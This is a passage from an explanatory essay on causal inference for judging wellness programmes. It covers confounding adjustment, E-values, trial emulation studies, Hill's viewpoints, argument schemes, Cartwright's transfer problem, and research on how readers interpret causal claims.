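The firm wants to know the strength of the last arrow. But joining and costs are also connected through habits, and the correlation mixes the two routes together. Pearl's adjustment formula removes the route through habits:

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(Y|X, z) × P(z), added up over every value of z

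Here z is the confounder. The formula takes the outcome among participants with each kind of habits, and weights it by how common those habits are in the whole firm. With average costs in place of probabilities, and half of the employees in each group, the result is:

- if everyone joins: $2,000 × 0.5 + $6,000 × 0.5 = $4,000
- if nobody joins: $2,000 × 0.5 + $6,000 × 0.5 = $4,000

The difference is zero, which is correct. The raw average of $2,800 for participants was instead based on the participants' own mix of habits. The formula works only if there are both participants and non-participants with each kind of habits. If no employee with unhealthy habits had joined, the firm would have no data on what the programme does for such people, and no calculation could replace that data.

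Adjustment also needs an accurate record of habits. Suppose the firm has only a questionnaire that puts 80% of joiners and 80% of non-joiners in the correct group. Adjusting for the questionnaire reduces the false saving from $2,400 to about $1,765, which removes only about a quarter of the confounding. This may help explain why adjustment removed only about a quarter of the false saving at the University of Illinois.

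Adjusting for a factor on the path from cause to outcome can hide a real effect. Suppose the firm draws lots for 500 places, and 100 of the 250 participants with unhealthy habits change them because of the programme, cutting their costs to $2,000 each. Participants then average $3,200 and everyone else $4,000, a saving of $800 per person. But if an analyst compares people who have the same habits at the end of the year, both groups average $2,000 among the healthy and $6,000 among the unhealthy, so the comparison shows no saving. In the diagram, the arrows now run from joining to habits and from habits to costs, so adjusting for habits removes the effect that the firm wants to measure.

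Adjusting for a factor can also create a false effect. Suppose the firm uses a lottery to choose who joins a useless programme that sends every participant to a doctor. Other employees see a doctor only if they have unhealthy habits. An analyst who looks only at people who saw a doctor will find average costs of $4,000 for participants and $6,000 for non-participants. Joining the programme and having unhealthy habits both lead to a doctor's visit, and selecting people by a shared result (a "collider") makes its causes appear related. Adjusting for more factors therefore doesn't necessarily make a study better.

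The same correlations fit many diagrams, so the analyst has to use knowledge of how people join and what affects their costs to draw the arrows. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. A diagram with no arrow from salary to joining assumes that pay has no direct influence on who joins, and a personnel manager may know that this is wrong.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

If the diagram includes a confounder that nobody measured, researchers can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the result. Suppose a confounder is *a* times as common in one group as in the other, and multiplies the risk of the outcome by *b*. The largest risk ratio it can produce by itself is:

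a × b / (a + b − 1)

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017, is the strength the confounder would need if *a* and *b* were equal. Setting both to E and the result to the observed risk ratio, RR, gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR. The solution is:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A hidden confounder could explain away the doubled risk if, after the researchers' adjustments, it were 3.41 times as common in the higher-risk group and also multiplied the risk by 3.41. If either figure were lower, the other would have to be higher. For a risk ratio below 1, researchers divide 1 by the ratio before calculating the E-value.

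That exception matters in the invented firm. Of the non-participants, 80% cost $6,000, compared with 20% of participants, so the risk ratio for costing $6,000 is 4 and the E-value is 7.46. Healthy habits explain the entire gap, though an employer might think that no hidden factor could be so strong. Unhealthy habits are only four times as common among non-participants, but nobody with healthy habits costs $6,000, so the effect of unhealthy habits on the risk has no upper limit.

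For the nurses' ratio of 0.61, the E-value is 2.66. Adjusting for smoking, weight, blood pressure and other known risks had moved the ratio only from 0.54 to 0.61, so a further confounder of that strength would have seemed unlikely. A confounder would have needed a strength of about 3.65 to turn 0.61 into the trial's 1.29. But an E-value covers only confounding and does not account for a misplaced start time. A researcher who relied on it in 2000 could have correctly doubted that such a confounder existed and still reached the wrong conclusion about hormones.

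### Looking for an effect where there can't be one

Researchers can also test a comparison on a negative control, which is an outcome the treatment cannot have affected. If the treatment appears to change that outcome, something other than the treatment explains the difference. For a programme that started this year, last year's medical bills can serve as a negative control. At Illinois, any employer who asked for the earlier figures would have seen that participants already had lower bills before the programme began.

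This test stops working once researchers adjust for last year's bills, because the adjustment removes the gap. They then need another outcome that the suspected confounder would also affect. If careful people are more likely to join, the firm could check whether participants also had more dental check-ups, assuming the programme doesn't encourage check-ups. Injuries from falling branches would be a poor choice, because participants and non-participants would suffer them equally often however much their habits differed.

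In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), Wang and Schneeweiss used such checks in RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that imitated 32 drug trials with insurance records. They tested 35 control outcomes, some with no expected effect and others with a known one, and 83% came out as expected. One failure came from comparing two drugs that prevent blood clots. Neither drug should affect pneumonia, but patients on one were hospitalized with it at 0.83 times the rate of patients on the other.

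That suggests that the two groups of patients differed. Yet the comparison's main result, a ratio of 0.88 for heart attacks and similar events, was close to the trial's 0.81. In five of the six comparisons with a failed control, the main result agreed well with the trial. A failed control is therefore a reason to look for a problem, but it doesn't show whether or how much the problem has distorted the main result.

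### How often the results match trials

RCT-DUPLICATE tested the whole approach under favourable conditions. Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials they could plausibly reproduce with insurance records, and published a plan for each comparison before analysing the outcomes. They compared patients who were just starting each drug, and matched them on more than 100 characteristics. Across the pairs of studies, the correlation between trial and database results was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. In 66% of pairs, the database estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval.

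Much of the agreement with the trials came from adjustment. In one comparison of diabetes drugs, the ratio for heart attacks, strokes and similar events was 0.57 before matching and 0.82 afterwards, and the trial had found 0.87. The team also completed two of its analyses before the trials' results were public, and both predictions agreed with the trials. That is only two cases, but nobody could have changed the method in them to fit the trials' results.

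Agreement was much better when the records could closely reproduce the trial's design. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials where they could and 0.53 for the other 16. Some of the disagreements may have arisen because the trial and the database study addressed different questions. For example, a trial of an inhaler for chronic lung disease found a ratio of 0.85, but the database study found 1.13. Patients entering the trial had to stop their usual medicine, which can cause a temporary flare-up, and patients in the insurance records did not. However, the team divided the trials into closer and looser matches only after seeing the results, and it warns that differences in design, chance and confounding are hard to tell apart.

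A broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found weaker agreement. It collected 106 pairs from 49 studies, including most of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs.

| | All 106 pairs | 62 pairs with a closely matched design |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between results | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| No significant difference between results | 79% | 87% |
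| Observational estimate within the trial's 95% interval | 69% | 79% |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance | 50% | 58% |

The two studies differed significantly in 21% of pairs, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance if both studies in every pair had been estimating the same effect. The errors went in both directions, so the observational results averaged only 3% lower than the trials', a difference that chance could explain. That average doesn't help someone relying on one study. An older comparison, *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, also found little difference on average across 29 reviews, but classed 43.2% of the individual differences as extreme.

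Nearly all of these researchers knew the trial's result in advance, and only 35% of the 49 studies had a public plan or registration. Some disappointing comparisons may never have been published. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hemkens and others that included only observational research published before the matching trials, so nobody could have tuned that research to a known answer. In its 16 comparisons, the observational studies exaggerated the treatments' effect on deaths by about 31%. Those studies did not explicitly imitate a trial, so better design might have reduced the error.

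None of these figures describes wellness programmes. Drugs account for 93% of the pairs in the 2026 review, which left out behavioural, lifestyle and educational programmes because they are hard to standardise and measure. An AI assistant that cited the 79% to support an observational study of workplace exercise classes would be applying it to a kind of study the review excluded.

### The confounder nobody measured

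The main objection to this view is that no data can show that researchers have measured every confounder. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo accept this. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, thinks even the word "emulation" is too strong, because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment or the blinding that keeps patients from knowing which treatment they received.

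Three of the diabetes comparisons in RCT-DUPLICATE show how the problem can arise. The trials had compared a drug with a placebo. Insurance records contain no placebos, so the team's comparison group was patients starting an older, much cheaper type of drug. The team expected wealthier patients to be more likely to get the newer one, and insurance records contain little information about wealth.

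| Trial | Ratio in the trial | Ratio in the database study | E-value of the database result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARMELINA | 1.02 | 0.90 | 1.46 |
| TECOS | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.50 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.77 |

The trials found practically no effect on heart attacks, strokes and similar events, but all three database studies found a statistically significant benefit. The database patients also differed from the trial patients in age and sex, so wealth may not be the whole explanation. Each database study had passed its one control test. Two of these tests checked for a known effect on low blood sugar, and the third checked for no effect on kidney failure. The E-values would have been a better warning, because a fairly weak confounder could have produced ratios so close to 1. The best warning came from knowing how patients end up on each drug, which led the team to expect problems in these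 three comparisons.

Defenders of observational research can therefore answer the objection only case by case. They can point to an effect so large that only an implausibly strong confounder could explain it, or to a choice of treatment that had little to do with the patient's health. Comparing two similar drugs is usually more reliable than comparing a drug with no treatment, because all the patients were ill enough to need a drug and saw a doctor who prescribed one.

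Comparing employees who join a wellness programme with those who don't gives weak evidence of the programme's effect, because health and motivation influence who joins, and medical records capture motivation badly. A comparison between people who joined different programmes would be more reliable, provided that the firms offering them were otherwise similar, since everyone in it would have chosen to take part. That could help an employer choose between two programmes, but it would not show whether either is better than none.

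## The view that the whole argument must be weighed

Some epidemiologists and philosophers think that no single study, however well designed, can settle whether a recommendation is sound. Advice that an employer should buy a wellness programme depends on several claims, and a study usually supports only one or two of them. The employer therefore has to work out everything that must be true for the programme to save money, look for evidence on each point, and judge whether all of it together supports the purchase. The approach became famous in medicine, where researchers had to decide without a randomised trial whether smoking causes lung cancer.

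### Hill's nine viewpoints

The British medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill had been thinking about smoking and lung cancer for more than fifteen years when he gave *The Environment and Disease* (1965), a lecture to specialists in occupational medicine. In it, he listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal.

| Viewpoint | Question | Hill's example |
|---|---|---|
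| Strength | How large is the association? | Smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers |
| Consistency | Have different people found it in different places and by different methods? | 29 studies that looked back from the disease and 7 that followed people forward linked smoking to lung cancer |
| Specificity | Is it limited to particular people and a particular disease? | Lung cancer deaths were far higher among smokers, other deaths only somewhat higher |
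| Temporality | Did the supposed cause come first? | A diet may lead to a disease, or the early disease may change what people eat |
| Biological gradient | Does more of the cause go with more of the effect? | Lung cancer deaths rose steadily with the number of cigarettes a day |
| Plausibility | Can known biology explain it? | In the 18th century, nobody could explain why chimney sweeps got cancer of the scrotum |
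| Coherence | Does a causal reading fit the other known facts? | Lung cancer had become more common as smoking had |
| Experiment | Does removing the cause reduce the effect? | A fall in disease after people stop smoking would be strong support |
| Analogy | Has something similar had a similar effect? | After the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, weaker evidence would be enough against another drug in pregnancy |

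The case against smoking drew on several of these at once. Among doctors, lung cancer killed 0.07 in every 1,000 non-smokers a year, 0.57 of those who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 of those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 of those who smoked 25 or more. The lightest smokers died of it at eight times the rate of non-smokers, and the heaviest at 32 times. Hill argued that any other cause of this pattern would have to be so closely tied to smoking, and to the number of cigarettes, that researchers should easily find it. The E-value later quantified this kind of reasoning. The evidence on heart disease was easier to explain without blaming smoking, because smokers died of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers, and their diet or lack of exercise might account for some of that difference.

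Hill gave extra weight to similar results from different methods, because studies that repeat the same method can repeat the same flaw. In one example, researchers ask patients hospitalised with a stomach ulcer or a hernia whether they have had a recent crisis at home. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can postpone a hernia repair. Crises will therefore seem to cause ulcers, however many hospitals take part. Similarly, ten brochures that compare a wellness programme's participants with non-participants are little better evidence than one.

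Hill refused to turn the list into rules. He said that none of the nine viewpoints could prove or disprove a cause, and that none was indispensable. Among about 1,000 workers and pensioners at a nickel refinery in South Wales, 16 died of lung cancer and 11 of nasal cancer in ten years. At national rates, about one would have died of lung cancer and fewer than one of nasal cancer. Hill knew of no similar study, and nobody had identified the substance responsible, but he doubted that anyone would hesitate to call the refinery dangerous. Under a rule that required consistency or a known mechanism, it would not have been judged dangerous. For Hill, the basic question was whether any other explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect. According to Lucas and McMichael's *Association or causation*, one of his closest colleagues called the list an "aid to thought".

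Temporality is the hardest of Hill's nine viewpoints to treat as optional. Aronson (2018), in *When I use a word . . . Austin Bradford Hill’s viewpoints*, calls it the only true criterion of the nine, since an outcome that came first cannot be an effect. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* attributes this exception to Hill, although he makes none in his lecture. But passing this test proves very little, because almost everything an employee did last year came before this year's medical bills.

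According to *Pediatric acute kidney injury and adverse health outcomes*, other viewpoints, such as specificity, coherence and analogy, may now be of limited use. Many causes have several effects and most diseases have several causes, so a lack of specificity means little. Hill partly conceded this with the example of milk, which can spread diseases as different as scarlet fever and typhoid. Finding an analogy also means little, because researchers now know so much that someone with a little imagination can find one for any claim. Aronson disagrees about analogy, and counts similar side effects from similar drugs as strong evidence.

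*Does regular engagement with arts and creative activities improve adolescent mental health* notes that researchers have since applied the viewpoints well beyond epidemiology, including to behavioural science and health economics. Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, warns that some of the viewpoints become less useful as the system of causes grows more complex. That is a reason for caution in applying them to wellness programmes. Cigarettes are much the same everywhere, but a wellness programme combines several activities, and medical bills have many causes.

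### Laying the recommendation out as an argument

The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued common patterns of everyday argument, each with "critical questions" for testing it. In *Jumping to a Conclusion*, Walton and Gordon describe the pattern for correlations, which has one premise, that A and B are positively correlated, and concludes that A causes B. They regard this as reasonable but defeasible, meaning the conclusion stands only until someone finds a good reason against it. The three critical questions for finding such a reason are whether A and B are really correlated, whether there is any reason to think the correlation is more than a coincidence, and whether some third factor could be causing both.

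*The argument from correlation to cause in science communication* (Demollin, 2021) describes a stricter version by Leo Groarke and Christopher Tindale, which turns the questions into premises. The person making the argument must then rule out chance, a third factor and reverse causation, instead of waiting for someone else to raise them.

A recommendation also needs a step from cause to action. Walton and Gordon discuss a textbook example: there are more laws than ever and more crimes than ever, so to reduce crime we must eliminate the laws. Even if laws did cause crime, the advice would depend on the unstated premise that removing one cause removes the effect, but crime has other causes. The wellness recommendation also has an unstated premise, number 5 in the table.

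| Step | Wellness recommendation | Question that attacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Participants have lower medical costs than non-participants | Is there really a correlation? |
| Premise 2 | The gap is not due to chance | Could it be a coincidence? |
| Premise 3 | Nothing else both leads people to join and keeps their costs low | Could a third factor cause both? |
| Premise 4 | Low costs, or the good health behind them, do not lead people to join | Could the effect run the other way? |
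| First conclusion | Taking part lowers medical costs | Do premises 1 to 4 together support this? |
| Premise 5 | If taking part lowers costs, buying the programme will save this employer money | Would it work here? |
| Final conclusion | The employer should buy the programme | Does any other evidence point the other way? |

The layout makes it easier to see when someone has defended the wrong premise. For example, if the employer objects to premise 3 because healthier people may have joined, and the seller replies that the figures cover 50,000 employees, the seller has defended premise 2 instead.

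Demollin found a similar mistake in a news story. Researchers had tracked 62 people's use of Facebook on their phones, and found that those who used it more had a smaller nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. The researchers said they could not tell which came first. A news site still reported that Facebook addiction "causes decrease in brain's grey matter", and cited the brain scans as support. But the researchers had used those scans to measure the brain, so the scans supported only the correlation.

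Demollin suggests, as a further defence, showing that A is both necessary and sufficient for B. This standard is too strict. Smoking causes lung cancer, yet some people who have never smoked get it and many smokers never do. Most causes produce their effects only when other conditions are present, and those conditions may be missing where someone wants to act.

### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

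Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie focus on premise 5. Their main example is California's class-size programme, which had very good evidence behind it. A four-year trial in Tennessee randomly assigned about 7,000 children in 79 schools to classes of 13 to 17, classes of 22 to 25, or classes of 22 to 25 with a teacher's aide. Thompson (2009), in *How to tell when efficacy will NOT translate into effectiveness*, reports that children in the small classes did better in reading and maths, especially in the early grades and among minority and poor children.

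California passed a law in 1996 that paid schools to cut class sizes to 20 or fewer students, which came to cost about $1.6 billion a year. Schools had only a few months to prepare. In *Will Your Policy Work?*, Cartwright calculates that the state needed roughly 18,400 more teachers and as many more rooms. It had 65,714 classes and was reducing them to about 78% of their former size, so the same number of children would need 1/0.78, or about 1.28, times as many classes. Tennessee had enough teachers and rooms for its trial, but California did not. Schools hired many poorly qualified teachers, held classes in unsuitable places and took over rooms from other activities that had helped children learn.

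Cartwright and Hardie call good teachers and adequate rooms "support factors", meaning conditions the action needs in order to produce its effect. Cartwright compares them to the ingredients of a pancake, because a cook who leaves out the eggs gets no pancake at all rather than three quarters of one.

The class-size case illustrates the idea but is weaker as evidence for it. Cartwright says that smaller classes generally failed to improve results in California, but the official evaluation was inconclusive. Thompson notes that the state moved so fast that too few large classes were left for comparison. Test scores rose across the state as the programme spread, but *What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California* (Bohrnstedt and Stecher, 2002) reports that the improvements did not track the changes in class size. RAND's *Class Size Reduction in California* (2000) reports a small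 gain in the third grade while teachers' qualifications were still declining. A shortage of good teachers may therefore shrink the benefit without removing it, in which case the pancake comparison is too strict.

A formula shows why a perfect trial can still mislead. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, writes the outcome for each person as:

Y = a + bX + W

For the wellness programme, Y is an employee's medical bill, X is 1 if she joins and 0 if she doesn't, and W covers other influences on the bill. *a* is the starting amount, and *b* is how much joining changes the bill. Because *b* depends on the support factors, it differs from person to person, and a trial estimates only the average *b* among the people studied.

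Suppose the programme saves $1,500 a year for each employee who can attend classes in paid time, and nothing for the rest. In an office where 80% can attend, a trial would find an average saving of $1,200 per employee. In a warehouse where only 20% can attend, the average would be $300. If the programme costs $600 per employee, the office should buy it but the warehouse shouldn't, even though it works the same way in both. Cartwright adds that a workplace need not copy the original mix of conditions if a better one is available. The warehouse could offer paid time for classes, if that cost less than it saved.

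The action must also play the same causal role in the new place. A nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave families food and taught mothers how to feed their children. Evaluators at the World Bank credited this and other nutrition programmes with half to three quarters of the fall in malnutrition in the areas the project covered. Bangladesh copied the project, but after six years malnutrition was as common in the project areas as elsewhere. Families often gave the child the project's food instead of her usual meals, which went to someone else. And the project taught mothers, although men did the shopping and mothers-in-law ran many of the kitchens.

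"Food from the project" therefore meant extra food for the child in India but often not in Bangladesh. Cartwright concludes that a more general principle may have held in both places, namely that children do better when they get extra food and when whoever controls the meals knows about nutrition and puts the child first. The project put that principle into practice in India but not in Bangladesh.

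CfEY's *Causation in Evidence-Based Policymaking and Education* (2021), a guide from an education think tank, presents three tools from Cartwright and Hardie's work. An argument pyramid places the premises beneath the conclusion they support. "Vertical search" means looking for the right level of description, such as "extra food" instead of "food from the project", and "horizontal search" means looking for the support factors.

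### What a check of study design would miss

The AI assistant's original recommendation fails at premise 3, and a check of study design would find that too. But suppose the assistant instead cited the invented office trial, which randomly assigned people to the programme and found an average saving of $1,200. A warehouse owner who checked only the trial's design would find nothing wrong with it and might buy the programme, even though the remaining questions could reveal several problems.

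The programme might play a different role in the warehouse. If its health screening helped office workers who had not seen a doctor for years, it would do much less for warehouse employees who already had yearly check-ups. The screening would replace those check-ups, just as the food in Bangladesh replaced something people already had.

In the argument, taking part causes the saving, but the employer can only buy the programme and invite people to join. At the University of Illinois, just over half of the people given a place took part. An employer who pays a fixed fee for the whole workforce will overestimate the benefit if they multiply the saving per participant by the number of employees.

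Lower medical bills may also benefit someone other than the employer. If the employer pays an insurer a fixed premium, the insurer keeps the savings, at least until the next contract. This can happen even if the trial was well run.

The purchase could create its own obstacles. Thompson distinguishes conditions that already exist in a place from those the policy causes, and argues that the second kind should be easier to predict. California's shortage of good teachers was largely caused by the policy itself. Similarly, a warehouse that let hundreds of people attend classes during their shifts might have to pay others overtime to cover for them.

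Even a pilot on the employer's own staff might not reveal this, because it is easy to cover for 20 people. Cartwright makes the same point about California, where a trial in a small share of schools might have succeeded because those schools could find enough good teachers.

The last question in the table is whether there is contrary evidence. Walton and Gordon discuss an argument that it is safe to pet a small dog because most dogs are friendly. The argument may seem reasonable until someone notices that this dog looks like a pit bull. An assistant makes a similar mistake if it cites one favourable trial but leaves out the trial at Illinois, which found no significant saving. A reader can't detect that omission by checking the design of the favourable trial.

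### No rule for weighing the answers

An obvious objection is that a list of questions gives no way to weigh the answers. If a programme has a strong association with lower costs but no gradient, Hill's list can't settle whether to believe that the programme lowers costs. Lumer, in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, objects that Walton never developed the patterns systematically enough to lead people to true beliefs and good choices, and that many of them are fallacious by that standard.

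Cartwright concedes that there are detailed manuals for running a trial, and that outsiders can check whether researchers followed them, but that there is no manual for predicting what a policy will do in a particular place. Cartwright adds that philosophers have no good account of how experts make such predictions successfully. But an employer who relies on a trial alone is making the same kind of prediction without checking it.

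Partial rules exist for weighing the viewpoints. Aronson points out that some count for more when absent than when present, or the reverse. If bills fell before the programme began, that would be strong evidence that the programme didn't cause the fall, while a fall afterwards would be only weak evidence that it did. Aronson also says English courts typically treat an odds ratio of 2 as the dividing line for strength. One court did not accept that certain contraceptive pills caused blood clots, because the ratio was below 2. The line has some logic, because when a rare disease is twice as common among people who took a drug, about half of their cases would have happened anyway. But a fixed line can exclude real causes. Smokers' death rate from coronary thrombosis was at most double that of non-smokers, yet Hill thought there was good evidence that smoking was a cause.

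Another reply is to decide, before looking at the evidence, how strong it must be. Walton and Gordon borrow this idea from the law, where a civil claim needs only the balance of evidence but a criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Hill also thought the standard should depend on the consequences of a mistake. Slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, and fair evidence enough to replace a workshop oil that probably causes cancer. But Hill wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or burn a fuel they disliked in their homes. The break-even calculation applies the same idea to a wellness contract.

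The standard should apply to the argument as a whole. Cartwright warns that a conclusion can be no more secure than its weakest premise, and may be less secure. If an argument needs four independent premises and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is about 66%.

### When careful people disagree

Two careful managers could answer every question and still reach different conclusions. Suppose they both accept the office trial, but one thinks 30% of the warehouse staff could attend classes and the other thinks 60%. The first expects to save $450 per employee and would reject a $600 programme, while the second expects to save $900 and would buy it.

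This is a weakness if the employer wants a procedure that always gives the same answer. But the managers' disagreement is easier to resolve than a dispute over whether the programme "works", because they can see that they disagree about one number. The programme breaks even if 40% of staff can attend, and the managers can check the shift schedule to see whether that many can. Disagreements about how much weight to give an analogy will be harder to settle, because nobody can look up the answer. Aronson and the review of kidney injury differ on this point.

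### Mechanisms are easy to invent

A plausible mechanism is the easiest kind of support to produce, and a chatbot can write one for almost any programme. It can argue that a health programme will lower costs because screening finds diseases early, classes encourage exercise, and healthier people need fewer operations. It can just as easily argue that the same programme will raise costs because screening leads to more tests and treatment. Cartwright gives an example from child welfare, in which social workers press fathers to attend parenting classes. The classes might help a child by teaching her father how to care for her, or harm her because he feels humiliated and becomes aggressive.

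Judging claims by their plausibility can also lead people to reject true ones. Hill quotes a 19th-century essayist who thought it ridiculous that a ship's passenger might blame vermin for his typhus, a disease that lice do spread. Hill therefore considered a plausible mechanism helpful but not necessary.

The best reply to this objection is to treat a mechanism as a list of predictions. If wellness classes save money by getting people to exercise, employees with access to the programme should exercise more than those without it. The randomised comparison at Illinois found practically no difference in visits to the campus gym, so there was little sign that the programme increased exercise. In Bangladesh, caregivers in the project areas knew more about nutrition than caregivers elsewhere, so at least some of the lessons had worked and the problem came at a later step.

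People can also easily invent a mechanism for a failure once it has happened. The shortage of teachers in California is a more convincing explanation than most because, as Thompson argues, officials could have predicted it from the number of extra classes. Before signing the contract, the employer can likewise ask the seller for a written prediction of what should change first and by when. If the seller says that employees will exercise more within six months and they don't, the employer has a reason to doubt any saving that the seller later attributes to exercise.

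## Can people without training apply the tests?

The four views give a manager many questions to ask before buying a wellness programme, such as who decided which employees took part and whether staff could attend the classes. They help only if the manager can answer them and acts on the answers. Researchers have partly tested whether people can do this, mostly by giving students or online volunteers a short text and asking what it shows.

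Many adults have trouble telling a correlation from a causal effect. *Key Concepts for assessing claims about treatment effects* mentions a survey of a random sample of Norwegian adults in which fewer than 20% recognised that drinking alcohol can be associated with lung cancer without necessarily causing it.

People also tend to overlook how a study decided who got the treatment. *Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies* (Seifert, Harrington and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers showed people in restaurants short accounts of studies, some of which had assigned participants at random and some of which were surveys. On average, 63% of people drew a causal conclusion from the surveys, just as often as from the randomised studies. They also preferred conclusions that matched common sense, for instance that video games make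 boys aggressive rather than that aggressive boys play more video games.

### What a warning changes

The Pennsylvania team that measured causal wording in social science articles, Isch and colleagues, also tested whether a warning helps readers. They recruited 1,105 US adults with at least a bachelor's degree. As far as the team knew, none were practising social scientists. Most read one of the 28 abstracts that the team also gave to GPT-4.1, in one of the same four versions: the original with its causal wording, the original with a note on the limits of cross-sectional studies, the original with that note and feedback labelled as AI feedback, or a rewrite that described only an association.

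The team then measured readers' conclusions in three ways. First, it asked readers directly whether the study provided causal evidence. Silicon Canals reports that all three changes reduced agreement, by amounts the researchers call medium-sized, but that the average answer stayed on the "agree" side of a seven-point scale. Readers who agreed weren't clearly wrong, since a study can provide some evidence of a cause without establishing it.

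Next, readers summarised the study in their own words, and software classified each summary as causal or not.

| Version of the abstract | Readers | Causal summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 216 | 71.3% |
| Original with a note about the study's design | 229 | 64.2% |
| Original with the note and "AI" feedback | 202 | 59.4% |
| Rewritten to describe an association | 240 | 49.6% |

The note made a difference of about seven percentage points, which chance could explain in groups of this size. The other two changes had significant effects. Some people who wrote causal summaries of the original may have been reporting what its authors claimed. That can't explain the last row, where half the readers found a causal claim in a text that didn't make one. Part of the reason may be that readers don't notice the distinctions researchers intend. *Communicating research findings*, which tested three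 topics on a convenience sample, found that many readers saw no major difference between "predicts", "increased with" and "affects".

The third measure comes closest to a manager's decision. Readers said whether changing the supposed cause would change the outcome, which an employer has to believe before buying a programme. None of the three changes significantly affected their answers. However, a comparison with a separate group of 218 people, who had answered the same questions before reading anything, showed that the abstracts had shifted beliefs only slightly, so there was little for a warning to undo.

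Most readers seem to have held their beliefs before they started reading. Someone who has other reasons to think that exercise lowers medical bills can reasonably still think so after learning that one study is weak. So a manager may read and understand a disclaimer beneath an AI's advice and still make the same decision.

### How a story can outweigh the numbers

A recommendation usually comes with an explanation of why the action works, and that explanation can be false even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a firm gives a badge to every participant in its wellness programme with low medical bills, and to no one else. Then only participants have badges, and everyone with a badge has low bills. Both statements would be true even if the programme did nothing, but a reader could take them to mean that joining leads to whatever the badge represents, which in turn leads to low bills.

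Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, tested a story of this kind. Participants saw a table of 16 equally common cases, each with a choice (blue or green), an outcome (good or bad) and a symbol. They then decided how often to choose blue. They earned a dollar for a good outcome, minus a penalty that grew as they moved away from an even split. The outcome was good in four of the eight blue cases and four of the eight green cases. The colour therefore made no difference, and the best decision was to choose blue 50% of the time.

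The symbol worked like the badge, because a triangle appeared only when the choice was blue and the outcome was good. Some participants received advice which pointed out that triangles appeared only with blue and that the outcome was always good when there was a triangle. It recommended choosing blue more often. A reader who believed that blue produces triangles and triangles produce good outcomes would calculate:

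- chance of a good outcome with blue: ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔
- chance of a good outcome with green: 0 × 1 + 1 × ⅓ = ⅓

Half of the blue cases have a triangle, and all of those have good outcomes. Of the 12 cases without a triangle, ⅓ have good outcomes. A reader who fully accepted these figures would choose blue 75% of the time, although the true chance is ½ for both colours.

Even before they saw any advice, half of the 1,527 online participants favoured blue, and only a quarter chose it close to 50% of the time. Among those who had started near 50%, the triangle story raised the share of blue choices by about 10 percentage points, while a story favouring green, based on the same table, lowered it by 8 points. Participants who also saw a summary of the true results, with explicit advice to choose 50%, settled on average between the false story and the correct advice. In another version of the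 table, green really did double the chance of a good outcome, but many people who read the triangle story still chose blue more than half the time.

People also invented such stories without help. When Charles and Kendall asked 201 participants to write advice for others, about half of the usable advice on the main table described an effect that did not exist. Those who came up with the triangle story were, on average, more certain of their choices than those who gave correct advice, and people who received their advice also favoured blue. A colleague's confidence in an explanation is therefore a poor reason for a manager to trust it.

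The experiment was abstract and the stakes were small. Nearly half of the online participants also moved towards the triangle story when it came with a table that had no such pattern, so they may not have been paying much attention. But the results were very similar when these participants were excluded. They were also very similar among 103 university students in a laboratory, most of them at graduate level, and in an earlier version of the experiment that labelled the columns as a manager's action, an employee's action and the firm's profits. All of these participants could have found the right answer by counting rows in the table, but an employer reading a brochure can't do that.

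### What teaching achieves

A long course can considerably improve people's reasoning about causes. In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop, Feltz and Conway compared 113 students in two critical thinking classes with 284 students in three other philosophy classes at the same university. The critical thinking classes taught five rules over one semester, including not to infer a cause from a correlation alone and to allow for regression to the mean.

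The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case. For example, someone eats a chocolate bar one day, gets acne the next, and blames the chocolate. Most students could see the mistake and agreed to the rule, which the teacher summed up in a rhyme: "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls." For the rest of the semester, students practised on harder cases in no particular order. One was whether capital punishment works, a question on which people easily forget the rule because they already have an opinion. When students broke a rule, the teacher reminded them that they had agreed to it.

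To test the causal rule, the researchers told students that Moldova's crime rate had fallen by 3% in the two years after a new law. Students then rated how much reason this gave them to conclude that the law had reduced crime, on a scale where 1 meant no reason, 4 moderate reason and 7 very strong reason. The researchers included a second question to detect students who had merely learned to doubt everything. It added that crime had fallen by only 1% in similar countries without such a law. The follow-up 16 months later used different examples. The table shows the average ratings.

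| | Start of semester | End of semester | 16 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained students, no comparison group | 4.34 | 2.73 | 3.39 |
| Trained students, with a comparison group | 4.21 | 3.97 | 3.68 |
| Other students, no comparison group | 4.54 | 4.65 | 4.98 |
| Other students, with a comparison group | 4.15 | 4.24 | 4.17 |

At the start, both groups of students rated the argument with a comparison group slightly lower than the one without, so they evidently didn't see why the comparison mattered. By the end of the semester, the trained students rated it 1.24 points higher than the one without, while the others still rated it lower. Training had an effect of 0.91 standard deviations on ratings of the weak argument, which is large for this kind of teaching. The effect for regression to the mean was larger, at 1.42 standard deviations. Understanding that concept would help an employer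 compare costs before and after a programme.

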